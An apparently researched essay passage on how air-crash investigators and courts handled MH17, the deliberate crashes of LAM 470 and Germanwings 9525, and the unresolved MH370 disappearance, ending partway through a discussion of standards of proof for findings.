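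On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko, in their absence, of murder and of causing the aircraft to crash, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. All three had held commands among the separatists. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because it lacked evidence that he had contributed. The judges used intercepted calls, photographs and video to trace the launcher from Russia to a field near Pervomaiskyi and back.

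The court could not establish who had fired the missile. It thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this did not excuse the defendants, who had no right under the law of war to shoot down either kind of aircraft. In February 2023 the JIT said it had strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system. It also said it did not have enough evidence for further prosecutions, and suspended its inquiry.

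Australia and the Netherlands brought a separate claim against Russia itself before the ICAO Council, the agency's governing body, which can decide disputes between States. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires States to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia objected that the Council had no jurisdiction over events in an armed conflict. The Council rejected Russia's preliminary objections in 2023, and Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024.

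On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claim well founded in fact and in law. This was its first decision on the merits of a dispute between States. A Kremlin spokesman dismissed the conclusions as biased and said Russia had not taken part in the investigation. Russia was not part of the JIT, but it had sent at least six people to each of the Board's three progress meetings. In September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

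### Why a missile is easier to divide than a pilot

The Board could explain the MH17 crash from evidence that revealed little about any individual. It identified the weapon from fragments and damage patterns, and did not need the telephone intercepts and ground witnesses required to find the people responsible. The records that Article 14 protects most strictly, such as cockpit audio and medical details, were of little use against the suspects, who had never been aboard. The Board could also leave open whether the launch crew had meant to hit an airliner, which was a serious question for the court.

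When the suspect is a pilot, it is much harder for a safety body to publish the cause of a crash without pointing to that person. On a flight deck with two people, finding that somebody pushed the nose down may already identify who did it. Investigators also need to consider whether that person made an error or meant to crash, because the answer affects what airlines should change. The evidence for either often comes from the pilot's recorded voice, medical history and conversations with colleagues, so detectives and safety investigators both need the most protected records.

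The division between the safety and criminal investigations was incomplete even for MH17. A launch area inside separatist territory narrowed the list of suspects, which helps explain why Russia contested the Dutch Safety Board's technical findings so persistently.

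## LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525: findings of a deliberate crash

Safety investigators had to judge a pilot's state of mind to explain the crashes of LAM 470 in November 2013 and Germanwings 9525 in March 2015, which the Dutch Safety Board did not have to do for MH17. On both the LAM and Germanwings flights, one pilot left the cockpit, the other stayed behind a locked door, and the autopilot flew a working aircraft into the ground.

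### LAM 470

On 29 November 2013, an Embraer 190 of LAM, Mozambique's national airline, descended from its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet on the way from Maputo to Luanda and crashed in a Namibian national park, killing all 33 people aboard. Namibia led the safety investigation as the State of Occurrence, and the NTSB extracted the data from the flight recorders in Washington. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014), by Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations, describes the recordings.

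The first officer had gone to the toilet, leaving the captain alone. Somebody then lowered the autopilot's target altitude three times, to 4,288 feet, 1,888 feet and finally 592 feet, which is far below the ground in that area. The aircraft stayed level until the autopilot left its altitude-holding mode almost two minutes later. The directorate considered whether a flight computer failure had caused the mode change, but a failure would have put the autopilot into a basic mode, which did not happen, so it inferred that somebody had pressed a button.

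Whoever was in the cockpit manually extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag, and left them out. That person also kept adjusting the target speed, the last time 25 seconds before the recording ended, so they were conscious almost to the end. Throughout, the voice recorder picked up chimes and repeated banging from someone trying to get into the cockpit.

Test pilots from Embraer repeated the last 12 minutes of the flight in a simulator, and the result closely matched the recorded flight. The test showed that the recorded inputs would produce that descent in an aircraft with no faults, but not who had made them or why. The directorate had also not explained a warning that lit for six seconds as the aircraft passed 17,000 feet. The descent was already well under way by then, so the warning cannot explain why it began.

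Mozambique was the State of Registry and the State of Operator. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, Mozambican authorities gave a press conference on 21 December 2013, three days after Namibia's preliminary report. The Standard's *Mozambique plane crash intentionally caused by pilot* reported that João Abreu, head of Mozambique's civil aviation institute, described a "deliberate series of manoeuvres" by the captain, Herminio dos Santos Fernandes, but suggested no motive. Abreu needed Namibia's consent to reveal anything Namibia had not already published. AMOPAR, a Mozambican aviation association, rejected the claim that the captain had crashed the aircraft deliberately. Its members had reason to be cautious about an accusation made three weeks after the crash, but the recorded selections are difficult to reconcile with any attempt to save the aircraft.

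Namibia's investigators then went to Mozambique to look into the captain's private life, according to New Era's *Namibia heads to Mozambique to probe pilot’s life*. Their final report, published in April 2016, attributes the crash to inputs to the automatic flight system by "the person believed to be the captain", as quoted in Moores (2016), *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash*. The investigators wrote "believed to be" because the cockpit had no camera and they had to infer who was sitting there. The sentence describes the inputs and their effect but does not say that the captain meant to crash. The Namibian's *Mozambique plane crash was intentional* nevertheless said that the report confirmed an intentional crash.

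AeroInside's *LAM E190 over Botswana/Namibia on Nov 29th 2013, captain intentionally crashed aircraft* also gives the contributing factor: the crew left one person alone in the cockpit, which company procedures already prohibited. In the interim report of 1 December 2014, the directorate said it was reviewing threats from both sides of the cockpit door, but it made no recommendations. Less than four months later, a Germanwings pilot used the same method. An earlier warning might have led other airlines to stop leaving pilots alone in the cockpit, though few regulators act that quickly.

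### The leak and the prosecutor's announcement

Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 operated by a Lufthansa subsidiary, crashed in the French Alps on 24 March 2015 on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killing all 150 people aboard. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2016), searchers found the voice recorder that afternoon, and it reached the BEA the next day under judicial seal. After listening to it, investigators thought unlawful interference was probable. European rules then obliged the BEA to alert the judicial authorities, and it chose to continue its own investigation.

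The public learned about the recording from The New York Times, after an unidentified French military official told the newspaper that the captain had been locked out of the cockpit. Within hours, on 26 March, prosecutors publicly accused the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, of deliberately crashing the aircraft, according to AIN's *Pilot Unions Protest Germanwings Investigation Leaks* (2015). The Marseille prosecutor, Brice Robin, made the announcement on camera with the BEA's team present, FlightGlobal reported. Four days later the German newspaper Bild published what it said was a transcript of the recording. The BEA said it was "dismayed" and denied that any of its officials had leaked it, according to AIN's *Response to Germanwings Tragedy Does Not Inspire Confidence*.

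Pilots' associations objected to the leaks and the announcement. *Germanwings 4U9525 accident investigation* (2015), by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), said that the leaks violated the confidentiality principles of Annex 13. IFALPA's annual conference then urged France to comply fully with the annex. French pilots filed a legal complaint over the leaks without naming a culprit. Fox News' *French pilots suing over leaks about co-pilot* quoted one of their representatives as saying that the BEA would never satisfy the demand for immediate information and was "designed to resist that".

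The complaint about the leaks is well founded, but the one about the prosecutor is weaker, because Annex 13 does not govern criminal inquiries and French law lets a prosecutor publish objective facts to stop incomplete information from spreading. The leak gave Robin, the prosecutor, a reason to speak. However, the same provision forbids any assessment of the charges, and a statement about the dead co-pilot's intent comes close to one.

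Robin also spoke before searchers found the flight data recorder on 2 April. He was right about the main point, but the early translation of EgyptAir 990's cockpit recording had already shown how badly a first hearing can mislead. The quick announcement did have one benefit, as the next day the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. However, the BEA could have given regulators the same warning without naming the co-pilot or describing his purpose.

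### The evidence that Lubitz meant to crash

The recorders captured the whole descent. Times are in UTC, one hour behind French time on that date.

| Time | What the recorders captured |
|---|---|
| 09:30:24 | The cockpit door opens, then closes behind the captain |
| 09:30:53 | The target altitude changes from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest the A320 accepts; the descent begins |
| 09:33:12 | The co-pilot takes over control of the target speed, then changes it repeatedly |
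| 09:33:47 | A controller asks about the aircraft's altitude and gets no answer |
| 09:34:31 | The door buzzer sounds for one second |
| 09:35:03 | The target speed reaches 350 knots, the maximum |
| 09:35:32 | Somebody starts knocking on the door |
| 09:39:30 | The first of five violent blows hits the door |
| 09:40:41 | The ground warning sounds and continues to the end |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

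The BEA found no aircraft fault that could have contributed to the Germanwings crash. Controllers called the aircraft eleven times on three frequencies, and an air defence controller tried three more times, but no one answered. The silence alone is weak evidence of a deliberate act, because a pilot who had fainted might also fail to answer. However, the changes to the target speed, made over nearly two minutes, rule out a sudden collapse at the start of the descent.

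The recording also contained the breathing of one person until seven seconds before impact. The BEA attributed it to the co-pilot because earlier in the flight the sound had continued while the captain was talking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating. The breathing shows that he was alive but not whether he was alert. For about half a minute near the end, somebody moved his sidestick slightly, too little to disconnect the autopilot. The BEA did not explain this in its analysis.

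The evidence about the door is less complete than early reports suggested. On the A320, a person outside can enter a normal code, which sounds the buzzer for one second, or an emergency code, which sounds it for 15 seconds and then unlocks the door for five seconds. A pilot can override either code by moving a switch to "lock", which also disables the keypad for five minutes. The recorder picked up one short buzz and no long one. Lubitz may have locked the door after the first request, or nobody may have entered the emergency code. BEA investigators recorded the switch on a similar aircraft in flight and compared the sounds, but they could not identify it on the accident recording. The evidence therefore establishes that Lubitz did not let the captain in, but it is an inference that he actively locked him out.

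The strongest evidence of planning came from that morning's flight to Barcelona, which had the same two pilots. The captain left the cockpit for about four and a half minutes. While he was away, controllers cleared the aircraft to descend to 35,000 feet. The co-pilot set the target altitude to 100 feet for three seconds, then to the maximum of 49,000, and then back to 35,000. After the next clearance, he again set it to 100 feet for most of a period of nearly two minutes. He changed it to 25,000 feet two seconds before the captain buzzed to come in. These selections did not affect the descent because of the autopilot modes in use, and French controllers' screens did not yet display them.

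The BEA wrote that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". The wording is cautious, given that the actions had no evident operational purpose and the co-pilot repeated them only while he was alone. The altitude selections also make it much harder to attribute the later descent to momentary confusion.

Within days of the crash, a spokesman for German prosecutors in Düsseldorf said they had found medical documents indicating that Lubitz was ill and under treatment, ABA Journal reported. The prosecutors also announced that he had used a tablet computer in the week before the crash to search for methods of suicide and for information about cockpit doors. The BEA did not use these searches in its account of the flight, so the flight recorders alone can support its finding of intent.

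### What the BEA concluded about his illness

In March 2016 the BEA attributed the crash of Germanwings 9525 to "the deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot who decided to commit suicide". It also found that the medical system, which relied on pilots to report a decline in their own health between annual examinations, had failed to keep him from flying.

Lubitz had a severe depressive episode with thoughts of suicide in 2008 and 2009, during his training. In July 2009 Lufthansa's medical centre certified him fit again, on condition that the certificate would lapse if the depression returned. The decision came shortly after he stopped taking medication, and German rules did not require the centre to refer it to the national aviation authority. The BEA called this a missed opportunity for a different decision, but acknowledged that an outside review might have reached the same one. American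 officials issued him a certificate in 2010 after asking for more documents.

From December 2014 the Germanwings co-pilot consulted several doctors about poor sleep and vision problems for which they found no physical cause. On 10 March 2015 one of them referred him for hospital treatment for a possible psychosis. Two days later the same doctor signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash, but he never gave the certificate to Germanwings. Toxicologists later found two antidepressants and a sleeping drug in his remains.

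The co-pilot's relatives and private doctors had exercised their right to refuse interviews, and most of the BEA's experts would say only that his records may be consistent with a psychotic depressive episode. In its findings, however, the BEA stated without qualification that he suffered from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms. This is firmer than its experts' opinion and is the weakest part of an otherwise well-supported conclusion.

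### Why the medical system did not stop him

Self-reporting depends on a sick pilot recognising the problem and being willing to disclose it. The BEA thought psychosis might have impaired Lubitz's judgement, but it also found signs that he knew he was unfit, including an email to his psychiatrist about extra medication. Disclosure would have been expensive. He had borrowed about €41,000 towards his training. If he became permanently unfit, he would lose a career he had wanted badly, and his insurance would pay a one-off €58,799 and nothing for lost income. In December 2014 he had written that the condition on his medical certificate was making it hard to buy better cover.

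The Germanwings co-pilot's doctors could have reported him, but doctors in Germany can be jailed for up to a year for breaching medical confidentiality. A general exception covers acts that avert an "imminent danger", but nobody had defined what that meant for a pilot. A BEA survey found that such vague terms make doctors reluctant to report. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report unfit pilots. The co-pilot's colleagues did not notice anything, although he had six documented periods of sickness in three months and flew on 35 days in that time.

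Regulators had also assumed, when calculating the risk, that a second pilot would be able to help. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may have up to a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. ICAO assumes that the other pilot will fail to take over in only about one case in a hundred. A pilot who wants to crash may lock the other out or fight for the controls, so this protection largely disappears. The BEA therefore suggested a limit at least a hundred times lower, 0.01%, for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft on purpose. It acknowledged that this limit might be hard to meet, because psychiatrists cannot predict a sudden psychosis.

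### Recommendations and European rules

The BEA made eleven recommendations and asked the recipients to treat them as one package. They include:

- specific medical follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness, and conditions under which a pilot could fly while taking antidepressants
- measures by airlines to reduce the financial loss of pilots who become unfit, together with support groups run by fellow pilots
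- clear rules requiring doctors to warn the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to endanger the public, with legal protection for those who do

The BEA made no recommendation about cockpit doors. It considered fingerprint access, a key for the departing pilot, and moving the door behind the toilet. All would weaken security or add cost, and it judged that attacks by passengers remained the greater threat. It also did not regard a second person in the cockpit as a complete answer. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed his aircraft into the sea off Tokyo while the co-pilot pulled against him. Another person might still unlock the door or interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking, but the arrangement also lets one more person into the cockpit. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the practice based on their own risk assessments, and German airlines dropped it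 in 2017.

The main European reform was Commission Regulation 2018/1042, which applied from February 2021 after a pandemic delay. It requires airlines to arrange a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support programme. It also provides for drug and alcohol testing, which would not have stopped Lubitz. A separate change in 2019 added a mental health assessment to a professional pilot's first medical examination. Lubitz had passed psychological selection tests in 2008, before his depression, so the support programme addresses his case more directly than the initial assessments do. The 2018 regulation did not require doctors to report dangerous patients, although the BEA had found that a lack of clear rules on confidentiality contributed to the crash.

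### The family's objections and the criminal cases

On the second anniversary of the crash, Lubitz's father held a press conference in Berlin with an aviation journalist he had commissioned. He said that his son had overcome his depression years earlier and was not depressed when he died, and he accused investigators of concluding too soon that the crash was suicide. The timing of Robin's announcement gives some support to the complaint about haste. The 2015 prescriptions and the hospital referral conflict with the claim that Lubitz was not depressed, though the family was entitled to question a diagnosis that the BEA's own experts had qualified. Neither complaint explains why a pilot would select an altitude of 100 feet over the Alps, or why he would have done so repeatedly on the previous flight.

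German prosecutors closed their inquiry in January 2017 without finding grounds to charge anyone else. The French criminal inquiry ended in 2022, also without a trial. Relatives' civil claims against Lufthansa failed, and in 2021 a German appeal court held that medical supervision of pilots was the State's responsibility. No criminal court tested the evidence against Lubitz, so the BEA's report became the main public account of why the aircraft crashed.

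### The case for stating intent

In its preliminary report of May 2015, six weeks after the Germanwings crash, the BEA stated that the co-pilot had intentionally set the autopilot to descend until the aircraft hit the ground. The BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) lists what it investigated next: his medical history, how a pilot with a mental disorder could still be flying, and how to reduce the risk from other pilots in his position. Investigators could spend the remaining ten months on medical certification in several countries because they were no longer looking for a fault in the A320.

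If the BEA had said only that the co-pilot's inputs caused the descent, regulators could have treated the crash as a case of incapacitation and chosen the wrong remedies. Existing rules already addressed incapacitation with a second pilot and an emergency door code. The argument for a limit a hundred times stricter depends on the pilot having intended to crash. After EgyptAir 990, the NTSB did not determine the reason for the pilot's actions and proposed little about pilots' health.

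The BEA kept the industry's support despite the report's plain wording. IFALPA (2016), which had strongly objected to the leaks, welcomed the "fact based results of the proper investigation" and urged regulators to adopt all the measures. The Flight Safety Foundation commended the BEA for pressing regulators on medical privacy. The pilots had objected to how officials released the information and how early, and they accepted the same conclusion once the BEA published its evidence.

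A report linking depression to mass murder could lead other pilots to hide their illness, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. The BEA's proposals on antidepressants, income and peer support reduce that risk, and they are harder to justify without an honest account of what happened. A finding of intent also needs strong evidence. The BEA had a complete recording, evidence that the aircraft was working, and the altitude selections from the previous flight. The NTSB had less evidence for EgyptAir 990, where the recorders missed the last two minutes and two men were at the controls.

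The BEA could find that Lubitz acted intentionally without a firm diagnosis. He could have meant to destroy the aircraft while too ill to be criminally responsible, and the BEA did not need to settle whether he was. Its recommendations follow from facts it could document: he was taking medication that made him unfit to fly, two doctors knew how ill he might be, and nobody told the airline.

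## MH370: an investigation that could not determine intent

The investigators of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370) had neither flight recorder and only a few pieces of the aircraft, whereas the BEA had complete recordings from Germanwings 9525. The Boeing 777 took off from Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 00:42 on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. It vanished from controllers' screens 39 minutes later, and nobody has found the crash site.

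Malaysia led the safety investigation as the State of Registry. Its transport minister appointed 19 Malaysians, who worked with accredited representatives from seven countries, including Australia, China, France and the United States. The Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 published its *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) more than four years after the flight.

With no aircraft to examine, the team had to reconstruct the flight from recorded radar and satellite signals. It also searched the records of the aircraft, cargo and crew for anything that might explain the route. This work countered some popular theories. For example, laboratory tests showed that the lithium-ion batteries and mangosteens on board would be hazardous together only in extreme conditions over a long period. The one lapse in the maintenance records was an expired battery on the flight data recorder's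 underwater beacon, which could not have affected the flight but may have made the recorder harder to find.

### The turn back

At 01:19:30 the captain, Zaharie Ahmad Shah, acknowledged an instruction to contact Vietnamese controllers with the words "Good night, Malaysian three seven zero." A minute later the aircraft passed IGARI, a navigation point near the handover between Malaysian and Vietnamese controllers. At 01:21:13 its symbol disappeared from Malaysian radar. The symbol depended on the transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Without those answers, only primary radar can track an aircraft, by detecting echoes from its body.

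Malaysian military radar followed an echo that turned slightly right, then made a steady left turn back towards Malaysia. It crossed the peninsula, passed south of Penang and headed north-west until the radar lost it at 02:22. The military recognised the echo as MH370 from its track, considered it friendly and did not send fighters to intercept it.

The heights and speeds from this radar were badly wrong. It put the aircraft at 4,800 feet at one moment and 47,500 at another, and pilots in a 777 simulator could not reproduce some of the changes. The team therefore relied only on the positions, which other evidence supports. A civil radar near Kota Bharu picked up echoes along the same route, and at 01:52 a telephone mast on Penang registered the first officer's mobile phone, just as the echo passed south of the island. The mast recorded only that the phone was on, not that anyone tried to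 make a call. On a later test flight, phones struggled to hold a connection above 8,000 feet, although one connected at 20,000. The telephone company's expert warned the team against drawing conclusions about MH370 from the test.

The team also used the simulator to recreate the left turn near IGARI in six sessions, two of them flown by hand, and concluded that somebody had probably made the turn manually rather than with the autopilot. This is important evidence against the aircraft having drifted off course, but it is weak evidence of purpose, because a pilot with smoke in the cockpit might also turn by hand towards the nearest runway.

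### Satellite signals and debris

The aircraft sent routine reports by satellite every half hour. The last arrived at 01:07, and the one due at 01:37 never came. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *MH370 operational search reports*, the aircraft's satellite unit failed to answer an automatic query at 02:03 but was working again at 02:25. It then responded to periodic checks from the ground station, though nobody aboard answered two telephone calls. The unit made its last contact at 08:19.

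The time each of these signals took to travel to the satellite and back showed how far the aircraft was from it, which placed the aircraft somewhere on a ring on the Earth's surface. Small shifts in the signals' frequency gave a clue to its direction of travel. Analysts combined both measurements with models of the wind and the aircraft's performance, and concluded that the aircraft had turned south and flown on into the Indian Ocean west of Australia. They could place the end of the flight near the last ring but could not tell where along it.

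The team thought that interruptions to the unit's power had probably caused both the 02:25 log-on and the final one. The final log-on came seven hours and 37 minutes after take-off, and the captain had ordered fuel for seven hours and 31 minutes, so the engines had probably just run out of fuel and stopped driving their generators. The team could not say why the power had failed and come back the first time. Somebody may have switched it off and on again, or a fault may have cleared.

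Debris began to wash up in the western Indian Ocean in 2015. The team examined 27 significant items, confirmed three of them as parts of the aircraft's wings and considered seven more almost certain to be from MH370. Damage to two of the wing parts indicated that the right outboard flap was probably retracted when it broke away. Pilots normally extend the flaps to land on water at low speed, so a careful ditching is less likely, but the flap's position does not show whether anyone was still flying the aircraft. Pieces of the cabin suggested that the aircraft had broken up, either in the air or on hitting the sea.

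### What the team learned about the crew

The Malaysian police supplied much of the team's evidence about the crew: relatives' and colleagues' statements, financial records and airport camera footage. The team also had medical records from the airline and private clinics. The captain was 53, with more than 18,000 flying hours. The first officer, Fariq Abdul Hamid, was 27 and on his last training flight before his final check on the 777. The team found no money trouble, new insurance, family conflict or recent change in behaviour for either man. The captain looked and moved normally on camera before the flight, as he had before three earlier ones, and the radio calls contained no signs of stress.

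This is better evidence than relatives' impressions alone, but it has gaps. Doctors' records, not colleagues, had revealed Andreas Lubitz's illness. The Malaysian team found Malaysia Airlines' medical files so incomplete that it recommended the airline's medical centre collect all records from the clinics its pilots used. The team did not investigate the passengers. Its head, Kok Soo Chon, said that the passengers' countries had checked their backgrounds and found nothing, according to *New MH370 probe shows controls manipulated, but mystery remains unsolved* (Lincoln Daily News, 2018).

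### The captain's home simulator

On 15 March 2014 police seized a flight simulator from the captain's home. They recovered more than 2,700 coordinates from file fragments, most of them default locations in the game. But someone had entered seven by hand, and a line through them runs from Kuala Lumpur airport through the Andaman Sea to the southern Indian Ocean. The seven were in a file dated 3 February 2014, less than five weeks before the flight.

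The police could not determine whether the seven points came from one file or several. They found no data showing the simulated aircraft climbing, changing heading, or following a route like MH370's. They concluded that the simulator showed only ordinary game use.

The Australian search team took the simulator data more seriously. The ATSB's 2017 report on the search described a simulated flight that began much like MH370's route along the Strait of Malacca and then turned left into the southern Indian Ocean. The ATSB considered whether this should affect where it searched, but the simulated flight had gone further than MH370's fuel would have allowed, and its track did not match the satellite data.

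The simulator data is suspicious but does not prove a rehearsal. Picking seven points out of 2,700 risks hindsight bias, because with enough points one can draw a line to almost anywhere. But these seven were the manually entered ones, which makes the selection less arbitrary, and few people would plan a flight to an empty stretch of ocean. Enthusiasts do, however, use simulators to try things no airline would allow, such as running out of fuel far from land. The data is weaker evidence than the altitude selections on the Germanwings co-pilot's previous flight.

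The Malaysian team included the police findings about the simulator in the factual section of its report, but did not mention the simulator in its findings about the crew or in its conclusion, where it listed the reassuring evidence about money, health and behaviour. The team may have had good reason to give the simulator data no weight, but the report should have stated that reason alongside the reassuring evidence.

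### The police and French inquiries

The Malaysian police ran a criminal inquiry from the first weeks, looking at hijacking, sabotage and personal or psychological problems among those aboard. They never formally published their full report, so the public depends on the safety report for an official summary of the simulator evidence. Information mostly went from the police to the safety team, which had to rely on the police's interpretation of some of it.

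France opened its own criminal inquiry because four of the passengers were French. In July 2015 a man cleaning a beach on Réunion, a French island, found a flaperon, a movable panel from the rear edge of a wing. French judicial authorities took custody of it and sent it to a defence laboratory near Toulouse. In early August Malaysia's prime minister announced that it had come from MH370, while a French prosecutor said only that there was a very strong presumption that it had. French prosecutors said they were certain four weeks later, after matching numbers inside the part to a Spanish manufacturer's records.

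France's BEA assisted Malaysia's safety investigation while French judges held the first confirmed piece of the aircraft as evidence in a criminal case. The judges have not published a finding on the cause.

### What the 2018 report concluded

The team thought it more likely that somebody had switched off the aircraft's communications or interrupted their power, "whether with intent or otherwise", than that they had all failed. It found the later changes of course hard to attribute to system faults alone and wrote that the diversion "likely resulted from manual inputs". But it could not establish whether anyone other than the pilots had flown the aircraft, and could not rule out intervention by a third party or a technical failure. It ended its report by stating that it was "unable to determine the real cause for the disappearance of MH370".

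Readers interpreted this in very different ways. The Irish Times' *MH370 final report says ‘unlawful interference’ cannot be ruled out* (2018) wrongly claimed that the report had disproved the theory of pilot suicide. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Manual Inputs’* (Werfelman, 2018) said the investigators thought the departure from the route was likely intentional, though they had left intent open. *MH370 report does not rule out "unlawful interference"* (Creedy, 2018) objected that the investigators had raised the possibility of a third party without offering any evidence of one.

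Kok added to the confusion when he presented the report. The Independent quoted him as saying that the team was "not of the opinion it could have been an event committed by the pilots", which is firmer than anything in the report's conclusion. He also acknowledged that no group had claimed a hijacking or demanded a ransom.

The investigators accepted the comments that six foreign agencies made on the draft, and Indonesia's agency made none, so the report has no published dissent like Egypt's. Agreement was probably easier because the team had blamed nobody. The report's 19 recommendations deal mainly with hazards that existed whatever caused the disappearance. Vietnamese controllers did not ask Malaysia about the aircraft until 18 minutes after its symbol disappeared from radar, and Malaysia's rescue centre started work only at 05:30. The team also recommended better reporting of crew members'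 mental health. Before the report came out, ICAO required airlines to track large aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans. That should make a missing airliner easier to find, but it would not prevent a deliberate diversion.

### How far the evidence points to a pilot

The case for a stronger finding starts with the transponder signal, which disappeared 103 seconds after a calm radio call, as the aircraft was passing between two control centres and each could assume that the other was watching it. Somebody then turned the aircraft by hand, and it flew on for seven hours with much of its electrical system working. A fire or an electrical failure might explain the silence and the turn for home, but it poorly explains why the aircraft passed Penang, which has an airport, then turned north-west and later south. The investigation team itself thought an aircraft was extremely unlikely to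 turn and level out again without an autopilot or a pilot.

A hijacker would have had to take control within those 103 seconds or already have been in the cockpit during the last call. The two pilots had the necessary skills and were authorized to be there. Third-party involvement is therefore much less likely than the report's even-handed wording suggests.

However, investigators had no evidence of who was at the controls. Egypt contested the EgyptAir 990 finding even though the NTSB had both recorders. For MH370, little distinguishes the captain from the first officer except his experience and an ambiguous file from his simulator, so an accusation against him would rest heavily on that file. The USAir 427 investigation also shows that the lack of a known fault does not prove that none existed.

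The team could have written, without naming anyone, that somebody aboard had probably diverted the aircraft on purpose. That conclusion would have followed from its own analysis and shown regulators which risk to take seriously. It would not have been a finding of murder or suicide, because the person may have had another destination in mind, and nobody knows whether anyone was conscious when the aircraft turned south or when the fuel ran out.

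### What the wreckage could settle

The flight data recorder would be the most useful find, because it keeps about 25 hours of measurements and should cover the whole flight. It could show whether the cabin lost pressure, which systems failed or were switched off, and how the aircraft was flown on each turn. The voice recorder keeps only the last two hours, so it would have overwritten the diversion, but it might contain voices, movement or silence from the end of the flight. Either recorder could have gaps if somebody cut its power, as the NTSB suspected on SilkAir 185. More than a decade in seawater may also have damaged the memory.

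Even without readable recorders, the wreckage could show fire damage, the position of switches and circuit breakers, or the state of the cockpit door, though this evidence might not explain a motive. South China Morning Post (2018) quoted Kok as saying that answers "can only be conclusive if the wreckage is found", and the team's report allows for changes if new evidence appears.

Australia, China and Malaysia suspended the first search in January 2017, after 1,046 days and a sonar survey of more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed. In 2018 the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched another 112,000 square kilometres and also found nothing. In March 2025 Malaysia signed a new agreement with the company to search 15,000 square kilometres. Malaysia will pay US$70 million only if the company finds the wreckage.

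On the twelfth anniversary of the flight, Malaysia's accident investigation bureau, AAIB Malaysia, said that Ocean Infinity had surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres in 28 days of work, in March 2025 and from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, but had not confirmed any wreckage (Malay Mail, 2026). Bad weather had interrupted the work. KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up* (2026) reported that families of those aboard had asked the government to extend the contract, and to offer similar terms to other companies if this search failed.

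In June 2026 the Malaysian cabinet extended the contract to 30 June 2027 so that Ocean Infinity could finish searching the remaining 7,428.54 square kilometres. ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) said the company's ships would return to the search between November and April, when the sea is calmer, but Daily Maverick's *Malaysia extends search for missing flight MH370 by one year* (2026) said they would be working elsewhere in those months. Later events favour the ABC News account. A search vessel left Singapore on 22 November, according to UA.News' *Poszukiwania MH370 mają ruszyć 6 grudnia na Oceanie Indyjskim* (2026), and the airline's family support centre told relatives that the search would resume on 6 December. The transport ministry had not yet confirmed this on 5 December, according to The Straits Times' *MH370 families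 hope resumed search will finally bring answers after 12 years* (2026).

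## Standards of proof and the wording of findings

Malaysia's investigators thought someone had probably turned MH370 manually, but they wrote that they could not determine why it disappeared. Whether they were too cautious depends on how sure a safety body should be before it states a finding. Annex 13 sets no threshold, so each bureau chooses its own. Most have never written one down, whereas courts have had to be more explicit.

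### What courts and coroners require

A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure, and avoid giving a percentage. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Many American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard, to award punitive damages.

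An inquest establishes who died and how, without deciding guilt, so it resembles a safety investigation more closely than a trial does. Coroners in England and Wales nevertheless used the criminal standard of proof for suicide until the case of James Maughan, a prisoner who died at HMP Bullingdon on 11 July 2016. According to the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *R (Maughan) v Her Majesty’s Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2021), the coroner decided that the jury could not be sure Maughan had intended to kill himself, and withheld the formal conclusion of suicide. The jurors instead described the circumstances on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard, and found that he had intended to hang himself fatally.

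The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that outcome in November 2020 by three votes to two. Lady Arden gave the leading judgment and Lord Kerr the dissent (Jones, 2020, *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire*). The court applied the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, to all short-form conclusions, including unlawful killing, for which the Court of Appeal had kept the criminal standard. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Maughan* (2020) explained that the civil standard applies because an inquest is not a criminal proceeding.

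An inquest into a deliberate airline crash could conclude that the pilot died by suicide and the passengers were unlawfully killed. An English inquest jury could now reach both conclusions on evidence too weak to convict the pilot at a criminal trial. The law bars an inquest from framing its conclusion as a finding that a named person is criminally liable, but if only one pilot was in the cockpit, leaving out the name would not conceal who was meant.

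### "Probable" in Washington and Canberra

The NTSB must state a probable cause, but it has no fixed percentage for "probable". *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review of the NTSB for the research organisation RAND, found that the meaning changed with the publicity an accident attracted: "The 'hotter' the investigation, the more certainty is demanded". At times people inside and outside the agency treated "probable" as if it meant beyond reasonable doubt. This makes the EgyptAir 990 report harder to interpret. The NTSB may have declined to give a reason for the relief first officer's actions because it doubted the evidence for intent, or because it wanted near-certainty in such a prominent case.

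In a 2008 report on its methods, Australia's bureau, the ATSB, set out its threshold, defining "probable" as a likelihood above 66%. It reasoned that a very high standard would limit investigators to reporting the last few events before a crash, while airlines and regulators could dismiss findings that met only a 50% standard as weak. The ATSB had briefly used 75% before adopting the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007. Its *Investigation report terminology* gives the current version.

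| Words in an Australian report | Indicative probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
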